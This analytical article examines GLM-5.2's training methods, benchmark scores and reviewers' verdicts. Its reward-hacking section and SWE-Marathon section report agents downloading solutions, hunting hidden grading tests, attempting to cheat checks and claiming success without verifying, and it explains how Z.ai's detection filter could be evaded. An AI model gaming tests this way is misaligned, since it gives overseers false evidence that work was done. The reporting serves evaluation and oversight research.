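Reinforcement learning makes the choices in good attempts more likely, so it requires a way to judge them. To train GLM-5 as an agent, Z.ai had the model attempt each task several times and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts passed, the average reward was 0.25, so each success scored +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Every token in an attempt got the same score.

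This works less well when attempts are long. Some finish in minutes and others take hours, and a group can't be used for training until its slowest attempt is done. Z.ai's slime software runs the attempts and the training on separate chips so that neither has to wait for the other, but the model then keeps changing while a group is incomplete. By the time the last attempt finishes, the others may come from an outdated version of the model. For GLM-5, Z.ai discarded an attempt if any part of it came from too old a version, which probably removed a larger share of the long attempts.

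Compaction adds a further problem by splitting attempts into pieces. One attempt might fit in a single window, while another might need three summaries, making seven pieces of different lengths, four of work and three of summary. The later pieces start from different summaries, so they are no longer attempts at quite the same problem. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives this as the reason Z.ai moved to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that judges each attempt separately.

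PPO uses a second model, called a critic, that estimates the likely final reward at each point in an attempt. A choice gets credit if the estimate rises after it. In the simplest case, the credit for one step is

δ = r + V(after) − V(before),

where V is the critic's estimate and r is any reward received at that step. Suppose the critic gives the shop agent a 50% chance at the start. The agent finds the right file and the estimate rises to 70%, so that step scores +0.2. The edit that breaks gift cards takes it down to 40%, a score of −0.3. The repair brings it up to 90%, for +0.5, and passing the tests supplies the last +0.1. Under group comparison, the bad edit would have received the same credit as the repair. In practice each token's score also includes part of the changes that follow it, with less weight for more distant ones, because the critic's estimates are imperfect.

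Li and colleagues made two further adjustments for compaction. They gave every token equal weight, because weighting pieces equally would make an attempt with seven pieces count seven times as much as an attempt with one. They also reduced the credit for early pieces according to how much the model wrote afterwards, because otherwise each piece would be treated as if the final result had come right at its end.

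They tested the method on GLM-4.5-Air, an older Z.ai model with 106 billion parameters. All the versions below could use compaction during the test:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Group comparison | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| Full method | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| Full method without equal weight per token | 60.0% | 21.3% |
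| Full method without the correction for early pieces | 63.0% | 22.5% |

The table supports the change to PPO, but a critic alone was not enough. Without equal weighting of tokens, the model with a critic did no better than the model with no further training. The comparison also suggests that a long window doesn't make compaction unnecessary. Ordinary training with a 160,000-token window reached 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the full method reached 66.4% with half the window and up to three summaries.

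The evidence on single attempts comes from a companion paper, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, in which Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The model fixed 23.0% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs before training, 27.0% after training with groups of attempts and 29.8% after training on single attempts with a critic. The two methods performed about equally for roughly the first 400 steps, then diverged.

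Both methods in that comparison ignored any token whose probability had changed too much since the model generated it. Ordinary group training without this precaution collapsed after about 160 steps, while the new method ran stably for about 1,000. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, adding the precaution to group training raised the score from 84.2% to 93.5%, and the full new method reached 97.3%. GLM-5's agent training already included the precaution, so the gain from 93.5% to 97.3% is the better guide to what changed in GLM-5.2.

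A critic is another large model to store and train, and a poor one harms training. Hou and colleagues had to update theirs twice for every update of the main model, and freeze part of it to keep it stable. There may be simpler methods. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), published in November, trains on single attempts without a critic. *RECAP* (2026), published the same month, argues that the final result is a noisy measure of any one summary's quality, because so much happens afterwards, and proposes scoring each summary directly.

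### Combining the specialists

Training a model on one skill can damage another. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on reasoning, then agent work, then general conversation, and had to add a final stage to restore skills the model had lost. For GLM-5.2, the company merged more than ten expert models into one, which it says took about two days.

The technique is called on-policy distillation. The model being trained, the student, writes its own answer to a problem, and an expert model, the teacher, then rates each token. In the GLM-5 report, the rating is

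log(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token).

If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 60%, the rating is positive (about 1.1), and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the rating is negative (about −1.4). "On-policy" means the student learns from its own writing, so it gets corrections for mistakes it makes itself.

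This probably explains why two days were enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning may get one pass or fail from an attempt lasting several hours, while distillation gets a rating for every token and doesn't need to compare a group of attempts. Training the experts was the expensive part. The experts were Z.ai's own models, so distilling from them is separate from the claim that Z.ai also trained on Claude's outputs.

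### Reward hacking

An agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.2 did this more often during training than GLM-5.1 had. According to The Decoder, the model downloaded finished solutions from GitHub and searched its computer for the hidden files used to grade it. Sometimes it combined several commands to find the hidden tests, then used those tests to write its answer.

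How Z.ai builds its practice tasks helps explain why this was possible. For GLM-5, it created more than 10,000 tasks from real problems reported on public software projects and the changes that fixed them. Each task has some tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and others that should pass both before and after. This is a good way to get realistic tasks that can be graded automatically, but the answers to many of them are presumably still on the internet.

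Z.ai did not explain why the newer model did this more. Greater capability alone could explain the increase, because a more capable agent is better at finding shortcuts. So could longer attempts, which give an agent more chances to look for them.

The company's remedy is to use fixed rules to flag suspicious actions, then have a language model judge whether the agent was trying to get at the answer. The second stage is needed because the same command can be innocent in one case and cheating in another. Programmers often download code from GitHub, for example, and a filter that blocked every download would rule out many honest solutions.

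When the judge decides that an action is a shortcut, the system blocks that action and lets the attempt continue. Ending the attempt would waste hours of useful work, and the agent may still solve the problem properly. But the agent loses very little by trying a shortcut that gets blocked. If it later passes the tests honestly, the reward covers the whole attempt, possibly including the failed shortcut, though a good critic should give that step little credit. The filter also catches only actions that the rules flag first, so training could favour shortcuts that the rules don't cover. Z.ai has shown that the problem existed and that it built a defence, which is more than many developers disclose, but this does not show how often GLM-5.2 takes shortcuts in a customer's repository, where the filter may not be running.

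### Which changes made it a better agent?

No published experiment removes these changes from GLM-5.2 one at a time. Both training papers state that Z.ai used their methods for GLM-5.2, but they report results only for much smaller models.

Training is still the most likely explanation for most of the improvement in agent work. IndexShare and the drafting changes make the model cheaper and faster to run without improving its decisions, although they also let Z.ai run more and longer attempts on the same chips. GLM-5.1 was already better at long tasks than GLM-5 with the same architecture, and GLM-5.3 later improved on GLM-5.2 through further training of the same base model. GLM-4.5-Air gained 6.6 points from learning to work through compaction, which shows that this training can help by itself. But Z.ai also changed the practice tasks and the experts it merged, and either change could have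 contributed as much.

The larger window is easier to test than the training methods, because the weights are public. Anyone with enough hardware could give GLM-5.2 the same long tasks twice, once with the full million-token window and once with 200,000 tokens and compaction. If the results were similar, the window would matter much less than its place in Z.ai's announcement suggests. Testing the training methods would require training the model again without them, and only Z.ai has the data to do that.

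## How well does it code and act as an agent in tests?

Z.ai published 19 test scores with GLM-5.2. On some of the agent tests, the model came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.8, and on one it scored half as high. People could therefore cite the same table to argue that GLM-5.2 was nearly equal to the closed models or that it was clearly weaker.

Most agent tests work like the shop example, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks where the finished files pass automatic checks.

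The table below lists the main scores from June 2026, with the smallest gaps to the closed models near the top. GLM-5.2 ran at Max, its highest thinking effort. The GDPval-AA v2 row comes from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), and the other scores are from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*.

| Test | Who ran GLM-5.2 | Harness or limits | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
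|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Proximal | 1M-token context | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Artificial Analysis | 250 turns | 1524 | – | – | 1514 |
| MCP-Atlas | Z.ai | 10 minutes | 76.8 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 |
| PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench | 10 hours | 34.3 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Z.ai | Terminus-2, 4 hours | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85 | 84 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Z.ai | OpenHands, 400K-token context | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
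| ProgramBench | Z.ai | Claude Code, 6 hours | 63.7 | 50.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Tool-Decathlon | Official test service | 128K-token output | 48.2 | 40.7 | 59.9 | 55.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 2 to 10 hours | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| NL2Repo | Z.ai | 400K-token context | 48.9 | 42.7 | 69.7 | 50.7 |
| DeepSWE | Z.ai | mini-swe-agent, 2 hours | 46.2 | 18 | 58 | 70 |

Z.ai ran six of these tests itself, and outsiders repeated two of them. DeepSWE's maintainers measured 44% on their test, compared with Z.ai's 46.2%, and Artificial Analysis measured 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with Z.ai's 81.0%. Z.ai's figures may be slightly high, but not by enough to change the overall conclusions. Z.ai also reports two different Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for GLM-5.1, 62.0 on its GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, and 63.5 on the model card.

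### Tests where GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands, in areas such as software, security, data and system administration, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The four-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 therefore amounts to three or four tasks. Z.ai's main run used Terminus-2, a simple open-source harness, and allowed up to four hours and 500 rounds per task.

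In the card's second row for the same test, labeled "Best Reported Harness", GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 by 82.7 to 78.9. Z.ai got the 82.7 using Claude Code, with no time limit and a higher cap on output. But the row above lists Opus 4.8 at 85 with Terminus-2, so 78.9 was evidently not its best score, and 85 is higher than GLM-5.2's 82.7.

By August this test could barely separate the leading models. *GLM-5.3*, the model card for GLM-5.2's successor, lists six newer or stronger models that all score between 86.6 and 88.8. It also gives results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version for which experts reviewed each task and tried to close off shortcuts in advance. GLM-5.2 scored 4.6% on it and Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%, although the two were only four points apart on the old version. Z.ai's runs used Claude Code, with up to ten hours and 600 turns per task and three attempts at each.

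FrontierSWE is harder to interpret. The version that Proximal, its maintainer, used in June had 17 tasks, all engineering projects that take an agent many hours. The score, which Proximal calls dominance, seems to reflect how a model compares with others on the leaderboard rather than how much of the work it completes. Between 16 June and 14 August, GLM-5.2's score fell from 74.4 to 67.5 and Opus 4.8's fell from 75.1 to 66.5, as would happen if stronger models had joined the leaderboard.

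GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.8 at these projects, and far better than GLM-5.1. Proximal ran the test itself, so Z.ai could not have raised the score by choosing favorable settings. In a note that the X user elvis shared, Proximal ranked GLM-5.2 third, behind Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5. But Fable 5, which Z.ai's June table leaves out, scored 88.2 in August, more than 20 points above GLM-5.2.

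Proximal has since replaced this version. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the new one as a set of 34 tasks, such as rewriting git, the version-control program, in another language or training a weather-forecasting model. Agents get up to 20 hours per task. The main score is now the average result over five attempts, which is easier to understand than dominance.

GDPval-AA v2 covers professional knowledge work. Language models judge the results, and Artificial Analysis turns the judgements into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

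1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a ten-point lead over GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 should therefore win about 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Human work has a fixed rating of 1000 on this test, so by the same formula GLM-5.2 should beat it 95% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the judges. A language model may well rate a polished document with a hidden mistake above a plain one that is right.

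GLM-5.2 tied only with GPT-5.5. In the August card, GLM-5.2 has a rating of 1508 and Opus 4.8 has 1588. With that 80-point lead, Opus 4.8 would win about 61% of comparisons.

### The disagreement over PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can do a small piece of AI research. The agent gets a language model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, one powerful graphics chip and ten hours to improve the model by training it further, with no starter code or human help. The final score is an average over four starting models and seven tests of the trained models, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*.

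Sources differ on whether GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 here. Z.ai's June card has Opus 4.8 ahead, 37.2 to 34.3. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2 the same 34.3 but Opus 4.8 34.1, and so describes GLM-5.2 as the leader. Z.ai's August card again has Opus 4.8 ahead, 32.9 to 31.7.

GLM-5.2's score is identical in the first two sources, so the most likely explanation is that PostTrainBench's maintainers reran or rescored Opus 4.8 after Z.ai had copied the earlier figure. Fable 5's score changed much more, from 30.7 in the DeepLearning.AI article to 41.8 in the August card. Given shifts of that size, a lead of 0.2 points is too small to show which model is better. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were about equal on this test, and GLM-5.2 was ahead of GPT-5.5.

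This is still one of GLM-5.2's best results. The test is a real long-horizon task, with ten hours of choosing data, starting training runs and reading the results, and GLM-5.1 scored only 20.1 on it.

### DeepSWE, and a score that belongs to another test

DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 public software projects. In one, the agent has to add configuration files to a toolkit for building command-line programs, and in another it has to add a way to compare and merge XML documents. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no model can have read the answers during training. Hand-written checks test what the software does, however the agent built it.

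Every model uses the same minimal harness, and each attempts the full set four times, as Epoch AI notes. Datacurve's leaderboard for DeepSWE (2026) had these results on 20 June, each at the model's best effort level:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70% ± 4 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% ± 6 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% ± 2 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% ± 2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44% ± 2 | 129 |
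| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% ± 2 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 31% ± 1 | 149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% ± 4 | 134 |

The models that scored higher than GLM-5.2 did so by margins too large to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also took over 50% more steps than GPT-5.5 while solving far fewer tasks. But no other open model scored close to it, and it scored well above Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Brand had called GLM-5.2 "Sonnet-ish".

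GLM-5.2 scored 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, an older test, but some articles mistakenly give that as its DeepSWE score. A 62.1 on DeepSWE would have put it above Opus 4.8. It trailed Opus 4.8 on that test by 12 points according to Z.ai's figures and by 15 according to Datacurve's.

Agents also have to change existing software in SWE-bench Pro, but in smaller ways. Datacurve says that DeepSWE's instructions are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and that its solutions need 5.5 times as much code, so an agent has to work out more of the job for itself. The same models compare quite differently on the two tests. GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points on SWE-bench Pro but loses to it by 24 on DeepSWE. It improved on GLM-5.1 by less than 4 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 28 on DeepSWE.

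DeepSWE is probably the better guide. Its tasks are new, and the models in Z.ai's table score from 8 to 70 on it, compared with 54 to 70 on SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, another article from DeepLearning.AI.

### Building software from nothing

Two of the tests start from a description instead of an existing project. In NL2Repo, the agent has to write a whole repository. Z.ai blocked unauthorised downloads during this test, presumably so that the agent couldn't fetch the finished library instead of writing it. GLM-5.2 scored 48.9, about 21 points behind Opus 4.8 but only 2 behind GPT-5.5. It gained 6 points over GLM-5.1, one of its smaller improvements.

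ProgramBench has 200 tasks, each of which requires writing a complete program. Z.ai ran it in Claude Code without internet access and gave the agent up to six hours and 2,000 turns per program. GLM-5.2 scored 63.7, which looks modestly behind Opus 4.8's 71.9.

In August, however, Z.ai reported a stricter measure for the same test, the share of programs that an agent "almost solved". GLM-5.2 almost solved 19 of the 200 programs (9.5%), and Opus 4.8 almost solved 31 (15.5%). Much of the June scores must therefore come from programs that only partly work. GLM-5.2 had 89% of Opus 4.8's score by the June measure and 61% by the stricter one.

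### SWE-Marathon

Of the coding tests in Z.ai's table that have estimates of human effort, SWE-Marathon has the longest tasks. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built it from 20 projects that they expect would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. An agent may have to write a C compiler, port the Kubernetes server software from one language to another, or build a working copy of Slack. It gets two to ten hours, depending on the project, and is not told its limit.

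The agent passes only if the whole project meets the standard. Grading the Slack copy involves about 140 automatic tests, three deliberate crashes and an inspection by a second agent, which clicks through the finished product as a user would. The final score is the lower of the automatic and inspection scores, so a project can fail because of a broken interface even if everything else works.

The original paper tested 13 combinations of model and harness, and none passed more than 30% of attempts. GLM-5.2 was not among them, but Abundant AI, the company behind the test, ran it for Z.ai's June table. GLM-5.2 passed 13%, compared with 26% for Opus 4.8, 12% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for GLM-5.1.

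These percentages come from few attempts. Desai and colleagues run each project five times, which makes 100 attempts per model, and for a pass rate p the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/100).

The standard error is about 3.4 points for GLM-5.2 and 4.4 for Opus 4.8. The 13-point difference between them is about 2.4 times its standard error of 5.5, so it is probably real. The one-point difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. Attempts at the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty about how a model would do on other projects is larger than these standard errors.

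Abundant later revised the test, and the gap grew. On version 1.1, Z.ai's August card has GLM-5.2 at 19.4% and Opus 4.8 at 48.8%.

The paper is also useful on why long attempts fail. Its tests included GLM-5.1 but not GLM-5.2, so the findings concern agents of that period in general. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the logs of 526 failed attempts and sort them by cause:

- In 42% of the failures the agent submitted software that did not work, and in 31% it ran out of time.
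- Another 15% involved an attempt to cheat the test. Across all 1,300 attempts in the study, agents tried some kind of shortcut in 13.8%, and Abundant's checks stopped every one that the researchers identified.
- The rest either gave up early or declared success without checking properly.

In all but two of the 526 cases, judging by the logs, the agent could have found the problem before submitting if it had tested its work better. This is encouraging in one respect, because labs can train agents to check their own work.

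Long attempts also tended to get stuck. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, attempts with the least such repetition passed 41.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those with the most.

In 71 Terminus-2 attempts, the harness had to summarise the conversation. None of these passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Attempts that are going badly usually run longer and fill the context window, so this does not show that summarising causes failure. It does suggest that GLM-5.2's larger window and its training in writing summaries may have helped it improve on GLM-5.1, though we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

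### Other kinds of work

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of reasoning, coding and agent work. GLM-5.2 scored 51, up 11 points from GLM-5.1. The next-best open models, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 44, while GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. Z.ai closed more than two thirds of the gap between GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.8 in one release.

Very little of the improvement came from greater factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, the share of correct answers rose only from 24.2% to 25.1%. Scientific reasoning improved much more. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, level with Opus 4.8, up from about 5% for GLM-5.1. One would expect this pattern if Z.ai improved the later training and added few new facts.

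In Z.ai's reasoning comparisons with closed models, GLM-5.2 scored 40.5 on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8 on the full set, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Competition mathematics no longer distinguishes the models much. On the AIME 2026 contest, GLM-5.2 scored 99.2, GPT-5.5 98.3 and Opus 4.8 95.7.

GLM-5.2's results on tool use outside coding are mixed. It was level with the closed models on MCP-Atlas, where each task had a ten-minute limit. On Tool-Decathlon it trailed Opus 4.8 by almost 12 points and also scored below an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 52.8. The August card adds AutomationBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 26.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 41.0, and Agents' Last Exam, where the two were 2 points apart.

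AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis introduced in June, rates agents on office spreadsheets, presentations and memos. GLM-5.2 came third with an Elo score of 1,266, behind Fable 5 (1,587) and Opus 4.8 (1,356). These scores imply that it would win about 14% of comparisons with Fable 5 and 37% with Opus 4.8.

People also preferred GLM-5.2's websites to those of most closed models. It ranked second only to Fable 5 on Arena's Code Arena leaderboard for web development, where users vote on the results, scoring 1,593 to Fable 5's 1,654. The gap is smaller than on AA-Briefcase and means Fable 5 would win about 59% of votes between the two. Voters can judge a website in a minute, but their votes are weak evidence of whether the code behind it is sound.

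Arena's ranking of agents, which Lambert cited in his verdict, is based instead on jobs that users bring themselves. Arena assigns the model at random and measures five things: whether the user marks the task as a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, whether the agent carries out corrections, how fast it recovers from a failed command, and whether it tries to use tools that do not exist. Arena then estimates how much each model improves or worsens these results compared with the average model.

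Random assignment removes one weakness of the early praise for GLM-5.2, which came mostly from people who had chosen to try it. The jobs are also real, and include research, planning and documents as well as code. GLM-5.2 at full effort matched Opus 4.8 at no effort, which is good evidence about everyday requests. But the jobs are mostly short, averaging about 16 tool calls per session, so the result is weak evidence about work that takes hours.

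Z.ai's June and August cards don't include a GLM-5.2 result for Vending-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can keep to a plan over a long period by having it run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5's final balance of $4,432 on this test as the best by any open model.

### Why the gap depends on the test

Task length alone does not explain where GLM-5.2 falls behind Opus 4.8. It kept up on FrontierSWE and PostTrainBench, which take hours, but was far behind on DeepSWE, whose tasks fit within two hours.

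Some of the larger gaps could come from small ones that add up. Suppose that a project consists of nine pieces, each about as hard as a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, and fails if any piece fails. An agent that succeeds on 81% of pieces, as GLM-5.2 does, would finish

0.81⁹ ≈ 15%

of such projects, and one that succeeds on 85%, like Opus 4.8, would finish 0.85⁹ ≈ 23%. The actual scores on SWE-Marathon were 13% and 26%, so a difference of four points on short tasks could account for most of the difference on long ones. The number nine is only there to fit the data, however, and the same calculation gives GPT-5.5 about 21%, when it really scored 12%.

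This reasoning doesn't explain the Terminal-Bench 3.0 scores. If the tasks had enough pieces to bring GLM-5.2 down to its score of 4.6%, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 9%, but it scored 21.1%. Something else must have made the new tasks especially hard for GLM-5.2.

One possible explanation is that labs train on tasks resembling public benchmarks, as Lambert suspects, since DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 3.0 were both designed to be unfamiliar. But GLM-5.2 improved far more on DeepSWE than on the older SWE-bench Pro. This is some evidence against his explanation, because training for the old tests would probably have produced a larger gain on SWE-bench Pro.

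GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2, scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 two months later, more than Opus 4.8. So the base model was capable of this work, and GLM-5.2's weakness came from the training that followed. The score alone can't establish whether GLM-5.3 became more robust in general or Z.ai built practice tasks that resemble the new test.

GLM-5.2's results also seem to depend on how a test scores unfinished work. ProgramBench is the clearest case, because the gap was small when partial work counted and larger when the same programs had to be almost complete. FrontierSWE, where GLM-5.2 did best, compares models with one another, so a model can do well there without finishing much. SWE-Marathon gives no credit for a project that is nearly right. NL2Repo and Terminal-Bench 2.1 fit this explanation less neatly, but on the whole GLM-5.2 seems to have been better at getting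 far into a long job than at completing it. A programmer who plans to review and finish the work will notice this less than one who wants to leave the agent alone overnight.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models also depends on the closed model and the test. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 12 points on DeepSWE and trailed it by 19 on NL2Repo. GLM-5.2 was close to GPT-5.5 on NL2Repo, SWE-Marathon and FrontierSWE, but far behind it on DeepSWE. Someone choosing between these models in June would have needed to know which tests resembled their own work.

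Newer models have since scored much higher. By August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had both reached about 67% on DeepSWE, and Yicai Global's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reported that Claude Opus 5 led Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 42.7%.

### What scores at maximum effort leave out

Nearly everything above describes GLM-5.2 at Max. A user who picks High to save time will get somewhat different results, though perhaps not much worse ones. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reproduces a chart in which High achieves nearly the full coding score and Max uses far more tokens for very little gain. The chart comes from Z.ai and covers only coding, so the pattern may not hold for the longest projects, where a single extra mistake can make the whole attempt fail.

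Scores also don't reflect how much time an agent takes, provided it finishes within the limit. Some limits were very loose, such as four hours for a Terminal-Bench task. Programmers would usually wait far less than that, since the best agents solve most of these tasks within an hour, according to Desai and colleagues. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 tokens per task on its index, 37,000 of them for reasoning, while GLM-5.1 generated 26,000 in total. Some of GLM-5.2's improvement over GLM-5.1 therefore came from reasoning for longer.

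The harness also affects results, sometimes as much as the model does. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used about 12 times as many tokens per attempt in Codex as in Terminus-2. A score from mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, may understate what the same model can do in a more elaborate product such as Claude Code.

Finally, apart from Arena's, these tests don't involve a user. The agent gets one complete set of instructions and works alone until it finishes. In practice, people change their minds, leave out requirements and interrupt. An agent can save an afternoon of work by asking a sensible question at the right moment, but DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon would give it no credit for that.

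## Why did Zvi Mowshowitz rank it first among open models but well behind the frontier?

Mowshowitz published his assessment on 22 June, the same day Lambert published his on how the model felt to work with. Mowshowitz gathered scores from about a dozen leaderboards, asked his readers what they had found, and compared GLM-5.2 with the best closed models. He called it "a large step up from GLM-5.1" and likely the strongest open model, but substantially behind the frontier.

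### Benchmark scores as a ceiling

Mowshowitz treats benchmark scores for an open model like this one as "a de facto ceiling" on quality. He expects almost everything about the model except its speed and price to be worse than the scores suggest.

He doesn't defend this rule in the post, but his reasoning is probably that a developer chooses which scores to publish, which settings to recommend and which practice tasks to train on, and these choices tend to raise scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a small example when it tested the model in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mathematics scores from runs that used a custom Z.ai prompt specifying how to lay out the answer. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, which is closer to what someone would get by pasting in a problem.

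Closed labs make the same kinds of decision, so the rule lowers GLM-5.2's standing only if open labs gain more from them. Lambert believed that the leading Chinese labs gained slightly more. Scores can also understate a model's performance, for instance when a test uses a bare harness and customers use a better one. "Ceiling" is therefore too strong a word, though performance may still be more likely to fall below the score than above it.

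Mowshowitz did find a pattern in the scores that fits the rule. On well-known tests that a lab might train for, he judged GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.7 on average. It did worse on tests that are harder to target, though still very well for an open model. On LiveBench, which covers a mix of skills, it scored between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It came 16th on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 25th on Arena's leaderboard for text conversation. He thought the results looked "somewhat benchmaxxed, but not excessively", meaning that Z.ai had probably trained with the tests in mind.

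The pattern is only rough. Mowshowitz has no measure of how easily developers can target a test, and ranks on different leaderboards are hard to compare because WeirdML and Arena both list several versions of the same closed model. The pattern also has exceptions, such as GLM-5.2's second-highest score on Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending-machine business, a result that surprised him.

CAISI's results allow a better check, because they include one coding test that no developer could have trained for. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, asks an agent to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. SWE-bench Verified is public and has been a standard target for years. Both scores below are percentages of test cases passed:

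| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The public and unpublished tests differ in difficulty, so comparing odds, the ratio of passes to failures, is fairer than comparing percentage points. CAISI also uses odds to build its overall scale. Opus 4.8's odds of passing a test case are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the unpublished one. In percentage points, GLM-5.2 falls further behind both closed models on the unpublished test.

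The check supports Mowshowitz's view that GLM-5.2 is well behind the frontier when it is compared with GPT-5.5, but not when it is compared with Opus 4.8. The comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro supports him more strongly. GLM-5.2 had led that model by seven points on the Artificial Analysis index, but their PortBench scores were within the margin of error. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had advertised its coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Porting programs is only one kind of work, and GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at it.

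### Four to seven months behind, on five conditions

Mowshowitz then put a number on the gap. He wrote that one could make a case for GLM-5.2 being between 4 and 7 months behind the frontier, provided that one:

- counted only the core tasks it can do, and ignored missing features such as image input;
- ignored its weaker generalisation, or how well it copes with unfamiliar work;
- ignored that Z.ai had, in his view, distilled it from Claude;
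- left out the Mythos class, Anthropic's strongest models, which include Fable 5;
- counted from the dates on which models became public.

He doesn't explain how he got the range, but it matches the LiveBench result. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about four months before GLM-5.2. Lambert counted 6.8 months between Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2.

Most of the conditions make the gap look smaller. For example, labs use finished models before releasing them, so counting from the day Anthropic's own staff had Opus 4.5 would give a longer lag. The condition about the Mythos class is different, because Fable 5 doesn't change the time since a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level. Opus 4.5 or 4.6 had reached it months earlier. Fable 5 does affect how much better the best model is and how long an open lab will need to match it. Mowshowitz's phrase "substantially behind" seems to refer to this distance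 from the best model, so he could accept a figure close to Lambert's and still reach a less enthusiastic verdict.

Before the release, Mowshowitz thought the gap between open models and the frontier was larger than people usually said and was growing. He conceded that GLM-5.2 "undoes a good chunk of that", but wrote that the open models were still "not especially close". He thinks each impressive open release should shift opinion toward a smaller gap, and each day without one should shift it slightly back.

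A calculation with made-up figures shows how one release can outweigh months without one. Suppose an impressive open model has a 20% chance of appearing each month if the gap is steady and a 5% chance if it is growing, and someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. After four months with no such model, the probability that the gap is steady falls to 33%. If one appears in the fifth month, the probability rises to 67%. The evidence justifies both changes of view. Mowshowitz reversed only part of the way, which is reasonable for someone who thinks the scores overstate the model's ability.

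### What users reported

The post includes a few dozen reactions from X. Some are replies to Mowshowitz's request, though he noted that he hadn't received many, and the rest are reactions he found or received unprompted. He looked into the model partly because Teortaxes, a commentator whose praise for Chinese models he considers fairly restrained, urged him to. Teortaxes called GLM-5.2 roughly equal to Opus 4.7 in almost everything that involves only text. He also said it was the first Chinese agent he had seen work solidly towards a goal for hours, although he knew that several rivals offered the same feature.

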